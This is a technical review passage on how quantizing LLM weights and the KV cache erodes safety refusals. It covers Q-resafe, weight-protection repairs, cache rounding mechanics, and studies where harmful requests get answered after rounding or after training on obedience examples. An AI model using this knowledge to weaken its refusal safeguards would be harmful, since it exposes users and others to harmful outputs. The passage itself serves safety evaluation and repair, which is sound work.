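*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the largest losses of refusal. Under six sampling settings chosen to weaken refusal, Llama-2-7B's attack success rate was between 18% and 30% at 16 bits and between 30% and 42% after 4-bit AWQ, an average rise of 11.8 points. The paper reports a larger rise, from 0.3% to 42.4%, but that comparison used these settings only for the AWQ model.

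Even that may overstate the effect of rounding. An 8-bit build rounds about 17 times as finely as a 4-bit one, yet its average rise was almost as large, at 10.0 points. If rounding were the main cause, the 8-bit build should have stayed close to the original, as 8-bit builds did in Kaya's and Prosvirnin's tests. Something both builds shared, such as the software, may therefore have caused most of the rise.

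Prasad and Pal (2026) point out in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* that safety tests usually treat compression and temperature as fixed details. They study the two together, which can show whether a quantized model loses more refusals at high temperature than the original does.

Chen and colleagues also tested three methods that train the model on sample text as part of quantization: AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA. GPTQ and AWQ use sample text only to decide how to round. The table shows attack success on Llama-2-7B after training on either ten harmless conversations or ten that taught the model to obey but contained no harmful request.

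| Method | 8-bit, harmless examples | 4-bit, harmless examples | 4-bit, obedience examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 75.5% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 82.9% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 83.4% |

Halving the number of bits again made little difference, but changing ten examples raised the rate by 41 to 66 points. Al Hakim and colleagues note that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal in a model with unrounded weights. The training therefore probably caused most of the weakening, but confirming this would require testing a 16-bit model with the same training.

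### What would have changed anyway

Most audits compare one set of replies from the original model with one set from the quantized copy. They rarely measure how much the replies' labels vary when nothing important has changed, although Larsen's repeated runs and Kaya's 8-bit builds both showed such variation.

A rough calculation shows how large a shift chance alone can produce. If $n$ labels change and each change is equally likely to go either way, the net change has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$. Two of Kaya's 4-bit builds changed about 18% of labels, which would be 54 out of 300 and give a standard deviation of about 7 prompts. A net change of 15 prompts, or 5 points, would not be surprising, so the 4.3-point rise in compliance with harmful requests in Qwen3-4B could be chance, but the 11-point rise for deception probably isn't.

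Single examples are even weaker evidence. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) concludes that compression systematically degrades guardrails, and illustrates this with a request that a model refuses at 16 bits and answers in NF4. Churn alone would produce such examples, without any systematic degradation.

### Larger models and low-precision training

The models whose refusal rates appear above all have 9 billion weights or fewer. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) describes tests of quantized models up to Gemma-4-31B, but those tests measure bias instead of refusal. These audits therefore can't show whether larger models lose fewer refusals when quantized.

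There is also little evidence on models trained to run at low precision. LLM-QAT includes the rounding in training, but Chen and colleagues applied it to a finished chat model, so this extra training could also erode the model's earlier safety training. A developer who includes the rounding from the start can run the safety tests on the rounded weights. The comparison with a 16-bit original then matters much less, unless someone quantizes the model again.

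### Repair by retraining

Chen and colleagues' repair method, also called Q-resafe, trains the quantized model to answer more like the original:

1. It sends a set of prompts to both models and labels the original's reply $y_w$ as better and the quantized model's reply $y_l$ as worse.
2. It scores each weight by multiplying the weight by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the weight matters for the replies. It then selects the top 60%, and repeats the selection every 1,000 training steps.
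3. It adjusts only the selected weights, using a standard method for learning from preferences.
4. It rounds the adjustments to the same low-precision format and adds them to the quantized weights.

For each prompt $x$, the training in step 3 minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_Q(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{Q_0}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_Q(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{Q_0}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

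Here $\pi_{Q_0}$ and $\pi_Q$ are the probabilities that the quantized model gives a reply before and after the repair, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training reacts. The loss falls when the original model's reply becomes more likely relative to the quantized model's own reply.

On a 4-bit Llama-2-7B, the repair, which adjusts only selected weights, cut attack success from 42.2% to 1.8% in 1.2 hours of GPU time. Adjusting all the weights cut it to 1.6% in 2.1 hours, so selecting weights mainly saves time. On a QLoRA model, the repair and ordinary preference training without the selection both gave 2.4%, but the ordinary training took 3.8 hours instead of 1.2.

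The repaired model scored 7.1 on MT-Bench, a test of general chat quality, compared with 6.65 for the original, so the extra training did more than undo the rounding. One weakness of the labelling rule is that it always prefers the original's reply, even when the original answers a harmful request that the quantized copy refuses. In that case, the repair trains the copy to answer.

### Repair by leaving weights unrounded

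Al Hakim and colleagues' method, critical weight protection, needs no retraining. It first measures how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight $\theta$, by averaging the squared gradient over 128 examples. It does this once with safety examples, giving $I_{\text{safe}}$, and once with general text, giving $I_{\text{gen}}$. The safety score is

$$\text{SafeScore}(\theta) = I_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \beta\, I_{\text{gen}}(\theta)$$

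with $\beta = 1$ in the main test, so a weight scores highly if it matters more for safety than for general ability. The method adds a similar score for fairness, keeps the top 60% of weights in 16 bits, and rounds the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. The table shows the share of safe replies to harmful prompts in three languages.

| Model and language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
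| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | 81.4% | 77.6% | 89.1% |
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |

The protected Llama gave more than four times as many safe replies in Korean as the original did. Preserving weights cannot explain this, because it should only restore the model's original behaviour. The remaining rounding error may push the model towards refusal, as some errors did in Kaya's work, or the test conditions may have differed. The protected models followed ordinary instructions about as well as the originals, but that does not show whether they also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. When Chen and colleagues applied a similar idea to AWQ, attack success on Llama-2-7B at 4 bits returned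 to within 1.3 points of the original, which is the result preservation should produce.

Protection also costs much of the memory that quantization was meant to save. With 60% of the weights in 16 bits and 40% in 4, the average is

$$0.6 \times 16 + 0.4 \times 4 = 11.2 \text{ bits per weight}$$

before counting the record of which weights are which. A model with 8 billion weights would take about 11 gigabytes, more than the 8 gigabytes of an 8-bit build. In Al Hakim's own tests, the two 8-bit methods that set their activation scales while the model runs stayed close to the original on most safety measures without any repair. Protecting only 20% of the weights brings the average down to 6.4 bits. On Llama-3.1-8B, this still gave a lower attack success rate than the original on English prompts (6.7% against 9.7%), but accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell by 2.7 points.

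## Quantizing the KV cache: a new error for every request

A build's weight error is the same for every request, but the error in a rounded cache depends on the text. If $K(x)$ holds the keys that a text $x$ produces in one layer, their error is

$$E_K(x) = \text{dequant}(Q(K(x))) - K(x)$$

### One large coordinate can erase the others

Suppose a server stores a key with four coordinates, (0.3, −0.5, 0.8, 48), using 4 bits per coordinate and a single scale. The 16 levels run evenly from −0.5 to 48, so the step between them is 48.5/15, or about 3.2. The three small coordinates all round to −0.5, and the differences between them disappear. If another text gives 12 instead of 48 for the last coordinate, the step falls to 12.5/15, or about 0.83, and 0.3 and 0.8 round to different levels.

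| Last coordinate | Step | 0.3 becomes | −0.5 becomes | 0.8 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 3.23 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 0.33 | −0.5 | 1.17 |

Both rows use the same weights, format and software. Only the text differs, and that changes the largest error in the small coordinates from 1.3 to 0.37.

### Which numbers share a scale

If an integer format uses a single scale for all of a layer's keys, one extreme coordinate in any token's key widens the quantization step for every other token. Giving each token its own scale, usually a separate one for each head, limits the effect to one key, but the small coordinates in that key still share a scale with the outlier, as in the example.

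Using a separate scale for each channel keeps an outlier channel from affecting the precision of the others. If four neighbouring tokens have the values 48, 47, 50 and 46 in the outlier channel, that channel's range is only 4 and its 4-bit step is 0.27, while the other channels keep finer steps. KIVI, a 2024 method by Liu and colleagues that many later studies build on, uses one scale per channel for keys and one per token for values.

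A channel's scale has to cover a block of tokens, so each token's error depends on the other tokens in the block. Suppose a channel's values range from −0.5 to 0.8 over a block. The step is 0.087, and a coordinate of 0.3 rounds to 0.28. If the last token in the block has a value of 5 in that channel, the step grows to 0.37 and the same coordinate rounds to 0.23. Later text can therefore change the stored copy of an earlier key, even though it cannot change the key itself.

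The server also cannot set a block's scale until the block is full, so it keeps the newest tokens unrounded. Most of the tests in *KVarN* (Muller, Bich and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement. The first 128 tokens stay in FP16, the middle tokens go into 2-bit blocks of 128, and up to 128 of the latest tokens stay in FP16 until they fill a block. A conversation of 200 tokens has no rounded entries, while in one of 2,000 tokens more than 80% are rounded. A test made up of one-line requests and short replies would therefore hardly use the quantized part of such a cache.

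A token's neighbours can even determine how many bits it gets. Zhou and colleagues' method keeps a few tokens in each group at high precision, choosing those whose key coordinates have the largest total magnitude. If one token's key grows in magnitude, it can displace another token from this selection, leaving that token stored in only a few bits.

### Why keys are harder to round than values

Large outliers occur mostly in keys and tend to occupy the same few channels. To find their origin, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatternKV*, passed a token's embedding (its starting vector) through the model without any context. The outlier channels were already present, and adding context mainly increased the size and range of the numbers. Values had neither pronounced outliers nor a wide range.

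The cache error is therefore only partly new for each request, since the model determines which channels are hardest to round and the text determines how large their values get. Key distributions also drifted gradually during generation, in a different direction for each head, so a scale that suits the start of a reply may suit the end less well.

Errors in keys and values also affect attention differently. If rounding adds $\epsilon_{j,c}$ to channel $c$ of token $j$'s key, the score that a query $q$ gives that token changes by

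$$\delta_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{c} q_c\,\epsilon_{j,c}$$

and its attention weight changes from $a_j$ to

$$a_j' = \frac{a_j\,e^{\delta_j}}{\sum_k a_k\,e^{\delta_k}}$$

An error in the keys therefore shifts attention towards some tokens and away from others. Errors $e_j$ in the values leave the attention weights $a_j$ unchanged but move the output by the weighted average $\sum_j a_j e_j$, in which positive and negative errors partly cancel.

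Suppose a query gives two tokens attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their values in one channel are 10 and 0, so the output is 6. If rounding the values turns the 10 into 10.3, the output becomes 6.18. If rounding the keys instead lowers the first token's score by 1, its weight falls to 0.36 and the output to 3.6. An error of this size can occur with the four-coordinate key. For the query (1, 0, 1, 0), the key's score before scaling should be 1.1 but comes out as −1.0, and dividing the difference by $\sqrt{4}$ gives a shift of −1.05.

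*MixKVQ* (Zhang, Zeng et al., 2025) compared the two kinds of error directly by giving keys and values different numbers of bits in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Key bits | Value bits | Perplexity on encyclopedia text |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 6.46 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 6.81 |
| 2 | 4 | 8.13 |
| 2 | 2 | 8.87 |

When keys and values were both stored at 4 bits, cutting the values to 2 bits raised perplexity by 0.06, while cutting the keys instead raised it by 1.38. Muller and colleagues also found that the largest errors were mostly in the keys, which accounted for more than 98% of the top 5% of errors in Llama-3.1-8B with KIVI.

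A large key error is harmless if the query is near zero in that channel, because the attention score multiplies the two. In one layer of Qwen2.5-14B, *MixKVQ* found a correlation of only 0.16 between the size of a channel's queries and the quantization step for its keys. Step size alone is therefore a poor guide to which channels need more bits. The queries also depend on the text, including text the user has not yet written when the server rounds the key.

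### FP8 rounds each number on its own scale

In FP8, an outlier distorts the other coordinates in the same key much less, because the levels are closer together for smaller numbers. In E4M3 with a scale of 1, the key (0.3, −0.5, 0.8, 48) becomes (0.3125, −0.5, 0.8125, 48). The larger errors are in the outliers themselves. Between 32 and 64 the levels are 4 apart, so a coordinate of 49.9 becomes 48, and the error of 1.9 is larger than any of the three small coordinates.

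With a scale of 1, E5M2 can store a coordinate of 600, which E4M3 would clip to 448. Some AMD processors use a variant of E4M3 in which the same bits represent half the value. vLLM compensates by doubling any scales it loads from the model's files, but it does not double the default scale of 1. An uncalibrated cache on those processors should therefore clip at 240, the variant's maximum.

The arithmetic in attention can reduce accuracy more than the rounding of the cached values. When vLLM uses an FP8 cache with the FlashAttention 3 library, it also rounds the queries and multiplies in FP8. Kübler and colleagues tested this on NVIDIA's Hopper processors by asking a model to find one fact in a text of about 128,000 tokens. Accuracy was 91% in BF16 and 13% in FP8. Each attention output is a sum over every token in the context, and the processor's FP8 matrix units lose precision in the running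 total over sums that long. Moving the partial totals into a true FP32 register at intervals raised accuracy to 89%. A test with short prompts would not have revealed the fault, which does not occur on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell processors.

After the repair, FP8 caused little loss even with every scale left at 1. On mathematics, science and programming tests with long replies, Qwen3-30B-A3B lost at most 1 to 2 points of average accuracy and Qwen3.5-27B at most 0.7. Kimi-K2.5, which uses a different attention kernel, scored slightly lower with FP8 at every text length, and Kübler and colleagues recommend calibrating the scales in such cases. These averages do not show how many individual answers changed.

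### Errors that build up during a reply

Many tests of cache quantization use a long prompt and a short answer. The server usually processes the whole prompt with exact keys and values, and rounds them only afterwards. Every key in the cache then has one rounding error, and the model uses rounded keys only to generate the few tokens of the answer.

A long reply is different, because the model reads the rounded cache while it produces the keys that go into it. Suppose it is writing token 1,001:

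1. In the first layer, the token's key depends only on the token and its position, so it is correct until the server rounds it.
2. Attention in that layer reads the rounded keys and values of the first 1,000 tokens, so its output is slightly wrong.
3. The second layer computes its key for token 1,001 from that output. The key is already wrong when the server rounds it, and rounding adds a second error.
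4. The same happens in each later layer, and token 1,002 then reads all of these entries.

Muller and colleagues test this with a "pseudo-decode" method, which doesn't require the model to write a full reply. It passes a fixed text through the model in blocks and rounds the cache after each one, so that later blocks read rounded entries. In Qwen3-4B, the error in the attention outputs built up as the context grew. Finding a planted sentence in a long text was also clearly harder under pseudo-decode than when the researchers rounded the cache once after a single prefill.

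They also asked which errors do the most harm. Replacing the worst 5% of cache errors with exact values brought the model's token probabilities closer to the original than replacing the other 95%, although the other 95% contained more of the total squared error. To see what was special about the worst errors, they split the error in a key $k$ into two parts:

$$\|k-\hat{k}\|^2 = \big(\|k\|-\|\hat{k}\|\big)^2 + 2\,\|k\|\,\|\hat{k}\|\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

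The first part measures the change in the key's length and the second the change in its direction, where $\theta$ is the angle between the exact and rounded keys. The largest errors were mostly changes in length. A key that is 20% too long gives scores that are 20% too large with every query, so the same tokens repeatedly get too much or too little attention.

Their own method, KVarN, reduces these errors in two steps. It first applies a Hadamard rotation, which mixes the coordinates of each key so that a single outlier spreads over all of them. In a head with 128 coordinates, an outlier of 48 shifts each one up or down by only about 4.2. The model rotates the queries in the same way, so the scores stay the same. KVarN then assigns scales to the tokens in each block as well as to the channels. The table shows accuracy with a 16-bit cache and with two 2-bit methods.

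| Model and test | 16-bit cache | KIVI | KVarN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, following instructions | 81.0% | 80.3% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 82.6% | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 61.1% | 55.5% | 60.0% |
| Phi-4, following instructions | 63.6% | 60.6% | 63.4% |
| Phi-4 reasoning version, MATH500 | 84.9% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Phi-4 reasoning version, AIME 2024 | 62.2% | 57.8% | 61.7% |

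KIVI lost more on the mathematics tests, where replies run to thousands of tokens, than on instruction following, where they stopped at 1,280 tokens. This is consistent with an error that builds up over a reply, but the tasks also differ in difficulty. Length alone cannot explain the losses, since the Phi model lost 10.5 points on MATH500 and 4.4 on AIME, where its replies were about four times as long. The AIME figures are also noisy, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points across KIVI's three runs on Qwen3-4B.

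Longer prompts also increased the loss. When the models had to repeat a code from one line of a list, KIVI was 2 points less accurate than the 16-bit cache on Qwen3-4B with 100 lines and 16 points less accurate with 600. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap grew from 2 to 9 points. vLLM's *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* reports that 3-bit versions of another cache format lost the most accuracy on reasoning and very long texts.

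### A memory that the server rounds at every token

Some newer models replace most of their attention layers with layers that keep a recurrent state, a memory of fixed size that the model rewrites at every token. In Qwen3.5-4B, 24 of the 32 layers work this way. Shin (2026), in *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs*, gives the update as

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t\left(v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t\right)^\top$$

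The factor $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, shrinks the state $S$ slightly. The rest of the update replaces part of what the state held for key $k_t$ with the new value $v_t$, and $\beta_t$ sets how large that part is.

The server rounds a key once, but it has to round the state again after every token. Each error then fades along with the state. If $\alpha$ is always 0.95, an error halves in about 13.5 tokens, while new errors keep arriving. With at most $\delta$ of new error per token, the total cannot exceed

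$$\frac{\delta}{1-\alpha}$$

or 20 times $\delta$ in this example.

Shin measured error half-lives of roughly 1 to 14 tokens, but these half-lives did not predict which layers were most sensitive to rounding. When Shin rounded one layer's state at a time to 4 bits, the first layer accounted for 80% of the damage summed across layers in the 4-billion-weight model, although its errors faded faster than most.

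The formula also misses errors that build up when rounding repeatedly erases small updates. Suppose the levels are 0.1 apart, a stored number is 0.5, and each token should raise it by 0.03. The server rounds 0.53 back to 0.5 every time, so after ten tokens the number is still 0.5 instead of 0.8. Error feedback, a standard remedy, saves the lost 0.03 and adds it back at the next token, so the total becomes 0.56 and rounds to 0.6. The saved remainders take as much memory as an unrounded state while the request is running.

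On 200 school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-4B solved 60.0% with an unrounded memory, 59.5% with a 4-bit KV cache and 34.5% with an 8-bit state. With error feedback, it solved 60.0% using the 8-bit state. Many of the failures were replies that repeated themselves until they reached the 4,096-token limit. An ordinary language test over 256 tokens barely revealed the problem, as the same 8-bit state made a typical token only about 0.4% less probable.

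When Shin extended the test from 256 to 1,024 tokens, the loss from a 4-bit KV cache did not grow, while the loss from an 8-bit state more than doubled. The KV cache result seems to conflict with Muller's, but Muller and colleagues used 2 bits and much longer replies, and only 8 of Qwen3.5-4B's layers have a KV cache. A 4-bit cache may add too little error per token for the accumulation to show within 1,024 tokens.

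The state is not fragile in all such models. Falcon-H1, whose layers fade the state and add to it without first erasing the old value stored under a key, tolerated a 4-bit state with no measurable loss. According to Shin, serving programs currently keep the state in BF16 even when they round the KV cache. If they start to round the state too, cached and recomputed text could differ more, because prefill rounds the state once and decode rounds it thousands of times.

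### How serving programs set the scales

An operator has three main options: fix the scales in advance, calibrate them on sample text, or let the server compute them from each request.

vLLM recommends calibrating the scales for an FP8 cache. Its example measures the range of keys and values on 512 conversations, each cut off at 2,048 tokens, and saves the scales with the model. If a much longer text produces a larger key coordinate than any in the sample, the server may clip that coordinate. Without saved scales, both vLLM and SGLang use a scale of 1 for FP8, which SGLang's documentation warns may reduce accuracy. NVIDIA's *FP8 KV Cache* describes a version of the FP8 cache that requires calibration data.

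The way vLLM sets the scales has changed over time. In January 2025, the developer gshtras (2025) proposed setting them from the first real input to each attention layer and reported accuracy comparable to that of calibrated scales. Under that rule, one early text could affect the rounding of every later request. vLLM's guide describes a safer variant that sets the scales from a batch of random tokens at start-up and then keeps them fixed. One version of vLLM's scale-setting code has a switch for this variant, but another doesn't.

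Integer caches more often take their scales from the request. vLLM's 8-bit option sets a separate scale for each token and head, using the largest coordinate in the key or value. LMDeploy's *INT4/INT8 KV Cache* also describes quantizing per token and per head, for both 4 and 8 bits. For 4 bits, vLLM first rotates the vector, which reduces the outlier problem in the four-coordinate example. The rotation uses a fixed pattern of signs, so it does not vary between requests.

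If the KV cache is quantized with fixed or calibrated scales, all requests use the same scales, but none can change them. Other users' text also has no effect on the scales when each token and head has its own. However, requests that reuse the same cached prefix share its rounded entries and any errors in them.

Servers that quantize activations, however, may compute a scale from whatever is passing through the model at that moment. An older vLLM guide describes an FP8 mode that finds the smallest and largest activations in each forward pass. If one scale covers the whole tensor, every request in the batch shares it. Suppose the largest activation in a batch is 44.8. The FP8 scale is then 44.8/448, or 0.1, and an activation of 0.3 in a user's request keeps its exact value. If someone else's request in the same batch contains an activation of 56, the scale becomes 0.125 and the user's 0.3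 becomes 0.3125.

Here the content of other people's requests affects a user's numbers, unlike in batch effects that come only from the order of addition. A separate scale for each token keeps requests from affecting each other's rounding, and so does a fixed scale for the whole tensor. *Compression Schemes*, the guide to LLM Compressor, a tool that prepares models for vLLM, describes both options.

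### Chunk boundaries and cache hits

The length of a prefill chunk matters if attention reads the current chunk's keys before they are rounded and takes only earlier keys from the cache, because the length then determines which keys are read in rounded form. It doesn't matter in designs that round every key before attention reads it.

Under the second design, the same 3,000-token prompt can get three different errors. If the server processes the prompt in a single chunk, no prompt token attends to a rounded key. If it uses three chunks of 1,000, the last 1,000 tokens each attend to 2,000 rounded keys. If the first 2,992 tokens are already in the cache, only the last 8 go through the model, and all of them attend to the rounded cache. The server's load and earlier traffic would then determine how much rounding error affects the prompt.

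vLLM's FP8 mode with FlashAttention 3 appears to use the first design, since Kübler and colleagues describe the entire attention computation as running in FP8. With fixed scales, a chunk boundary should then not change which keys are rounded, though it can still change their last digits before rounding. vLLM's guide does not address chunks or cache hits, so an operator who uses another kernel would have to check the code or compare outputs.

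SGLang's 4-bit cache always stores keys in the same form, but prefill and decode can read the same key differently. Decode reads the stored keys directly. Prefill does too on one type of NVIDIA processor, but on another it first converts them to FP8, which can round them a second time.

### Weights and cache compared

Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* that the harm from rounding a number depends on the size of the error, how long the number stays in use, and how often the model reuses it. Weights last as long as the model build, whereas a cached key lasts as long as its text stays in memory, and every later token in the conversation can attend to it.

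| | Rounded weights | Rounded KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| When is the error fixed? | When the operator makes the build | When the server stores each token or fills a block |
| What does it depend on? | The original weights, the method and any sample text | The text and its length, the scales, the block layout and sometimes the chunks and cache hits |
| Who shares it? | Every request to the build | Only requests that reuse the same cached text, even if all requests share the scales |
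| Can one test cover it? | One set of varied prompts tests the same error that users will get | Only for similar texts and lengths, served with the same settings; long replies and long conversations need their own tests |

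## Refusal under KV-cache quantization

Rounding the KV cache introduces errors that vary with the text, which could turn some refusals into compliance. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, measured how often this happens in eleven open chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They kept the weights at 16 bits and rounded the keys and values to between 8 and 2 bits, with one scale per token in each layer.

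Of the 1,894 prompts, about 1,100 are harmful or improper requests. The rest test whether a model refuses safe requests or follows formatting instructions. All the main tests used greedy decoding without a system prompt and stopped each reply at 256 tokens. A classifier, WildGuard, labelled each reply as refusal or compliance. On 200 replies that two people also labelled, it agreed with their final labels 94% of the time.

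The main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that become compliance:

$$\text{ConditionalFlip} = \frac{\text{requests refused at 16 bits and answered after rounding}}{\text{requests refused at 16 bits}}$$

The table gives this share for AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests.

| Model | Refused at 16 bits | Lost at 8 bits | Lost at 4 bits | Lost at 3 bits | Lost at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
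| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.7% | 3.2% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 96.9% | 0.6% | 4.8% | 43.7% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 94.8% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
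| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 98.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 50.0% |

Models lose refusals at very different precisions. Qwen2.5-7B had already lost 5 of its 18 refusals on a small set of plainly harmful prompts at 6 bits. DeepSeek-7B and Phi-3.5-mini kept theirs until 3 bits, and Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B until 2. The three largest dense models lost few refusals at 3 or 4 bits. However, one appendix says the test of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model used a separate scale for each channel, which is a gentler method, so model size may not explain the whole gap between the two Qwen models.

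### Models that stop working altogether

Qwen2.5-7B loses refusals at a higher precision than any other model in the study, but it also stops working as a language model, which almost any quality test would reveal. At 6 bits its perplexity rises from 6.5 to 1,803, about 277-fold. (The paper gives 1,803 as the ratio, but that is the new perplexity.) Its pass rate on formatting instructions falls from 69.5% to 16.8%. At 4 bits the perplexity is about 45,000, compared with 152,000 for guessing uniformly among Qwen's roughly 152,000 tokens.

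Monitoring speed alone might not reveal that KV-cache quantization has weakened a model's refusals. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them. When Qwen2.5-7B did the checking with a 3-bit KV cache, it refused none of the harmful requests, but the server still produced 24 tokens per second, compared with 25 before quantization.

The 2-bit results also come from badly damaged models. Gemma-2-9B's jump from 0.8% to 91.8% between 3 and 2 bits coincided with a rise in perplexity from 11.7 to 2,589, and every model's perplexity at 2 bits was about ten times the original or higher. The models also refused many more safe requests. On XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and safe prompts that sound dangerous, Yi-1.5-9B's refusals of safe prompts rose from 2.0% to 85.2%, while it lost 54.9% of its refusals of unsafe ones. Xu and colleagues conclude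 that the models can no longer distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones.

Some of those refusals may be gibberish. For 16 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B complied when only the keys were quantized to 3 bits, but WildGuard classified its replies as refusals when the values were too. The replies were fluent and averaged 1,137 characters with only the keys quantized, but were garbled and averaged 76 characters with both quantized. A count of lost refusals can therefore understate the damage to a model that has become incoherent.

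### Refusals lost and gained

Mistral-7B is the paper's main example of a silent failure. With a 4-bit cache it lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. But the measure counts changes in one direction only. The refusal rates before and after rounding show how many requests must have moved the other way:

| Mistral-7B, AdvBench | 4-bit cache refuses | 4-bit cache complies |
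|---|---|---|
| **16-bit cache refuses** | 278 | 50 |
| **16-bit cache complies** | 44 | 148 |

Mistral-7B lost 50 refusals and gained 44. It switched between refusing and complying on 18% of requests, but its refusal rate fell by only 1.2 points, well within what chance would produce. At 3 bits it lost 56 refusals and gained 58. The 50 requests that now get harmful answers still matter to an operator, but these figures don't show that rounding made the model more compliant overall.

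The 8-bit results indicate how much refusal loss to expect from a nearly harmless change to the cache. Mixtral's perplexity stayed at 3.70 with an 8-bit cache, but the model lost 3.2% of its refusals on AdvBench and 10.0% on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Across all eleven models, the 8-bit losses on HarmBench ranged from 0.5% to 10.0%. Repeated measurements also vary. The paper's figures for Mistral-Small-24B with a 2-bit cache on AdvBench range from 41.6% to 50.0%.

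Thin margins would explain why Mistral-7B changes so many decisions. Without a system prompt, it refuses only 63% of AdvBench, so many requests probably lie close to the boundary. When Xu and colleagues added a system prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests, the loss at 4 bits fell from 15.2% to 0.6%. The reported percentages imply that the 16-bit model then refused about 512 of the 520 requests, which would have left far fewer near the boundary. With the same instruction, however, Llama-3.1-8B's loss at 2 bits rose from 58.1% to 74.4%.

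Other models did show a net loss. With a 4-bit cache, Phi-3.5-mini lost 24 refusals on AdvBench and gained about 6, and its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 63.1% to 58.1%. Its perplexity rose by 19%. At 3 bits, Yi-1.5-9B's refusal rate fell from 91.9% to 74.6% on AdvBench and from 44.1% to 33.4% on HarmBench, and its perplexity rose by 26%. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose almost fivefold at 3 bits, but it refused more HarmBench requests (76.6%, up from 65.3%), even though its loss on the one-way measure was 12.0%. Perplexity is therefore a poor guide to refusal, as the paper argues, although most of the largest refusal losses it reports came with an obvious decline in quality.

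### From simulation to a real server

Most of these runs simulate a quantized cache by rounding the keys and values, converting them back to 16 bits, and passing them to attention. To check the simulation, Xu and colleagues stored Qwen2.5-7B's keys and values in real low-precision formats on an AMD processor. Of 19 harmful requests that the model refused with a 16-bit cache, it refused 18 with 8-bit integers, 16 with FP8 and none with 4-bit integers. With simulated 8-bit rounding, the model also refused 18, and the request it did not refuse was the same one.

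The rounding itself therefore seems realistic, but the simulation also rounds the prompt's keys before attention reads them during prefill, which some servers do not do. The difference could matter for Qwen2.5-7B, because all 465 refusals it lost at 4 bits diverged at the first token. A server that reads an entire new prompt with unrounded keys would pick that token without cache error, but it would still use the rounded cache for every later token. Mistral-7B's 50 lost refusals diverged within the first 31 tokens, usually within the first ten.

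The more direct evidence comes from vLLM. On an NVIDIA RTX 3090, Qwen2.5-7B answered 100 AdvBench requests with three types of cache:

| Cache format | Requests refused | Original refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 99 | – |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 93 | 7 of 99 (7.1%) |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 69 | 30 of 99 (30.3%) |

The loss here is a real shift, since the model gained almost no refusals in return. With 99 refusals, the true loss could plausibly be 3.5% to 13.9% for E4M3 and 22% to 40% for E5M2. E5M2 did worse despite its wider range, so coarse rounding probably did more harm than clipping. The test covers one model, which is unusually sensitive to cache rounding, and does not measure whether the model's other abilities also declined. Even the simulated 8-bit integer cache, which hardly affected refusal, lowered this model's pass rate on formatting instructions by about 10 points.

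*Technical Report 145* (Kadadekar, 2026) found no clear effect in smaller models when vLLM's cache was switched from 16 bits to E4M3. Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B each received 1,003 paired prompts, which included harmful requests, bias questions and exam questions. Safety scores fell by 0.4, 0.6 and 3.1 points, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Across the three models, 80 flips made replies less safe and 65 made them safer.

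The two studies are compatible. Qwen2.5-1.5B's safety score fell by 6 points in Kadadekar's test on 100 AdvBench requests, the same as the fall in Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate with E4M3. The smaller model's drop could still be due to chance. Both results suggest that E4M3 does little harm to most models and that the Qwen2.5 family should be tested further. Neither study tested E4M3 in vLLM on a model with more than 7 billion parameters.

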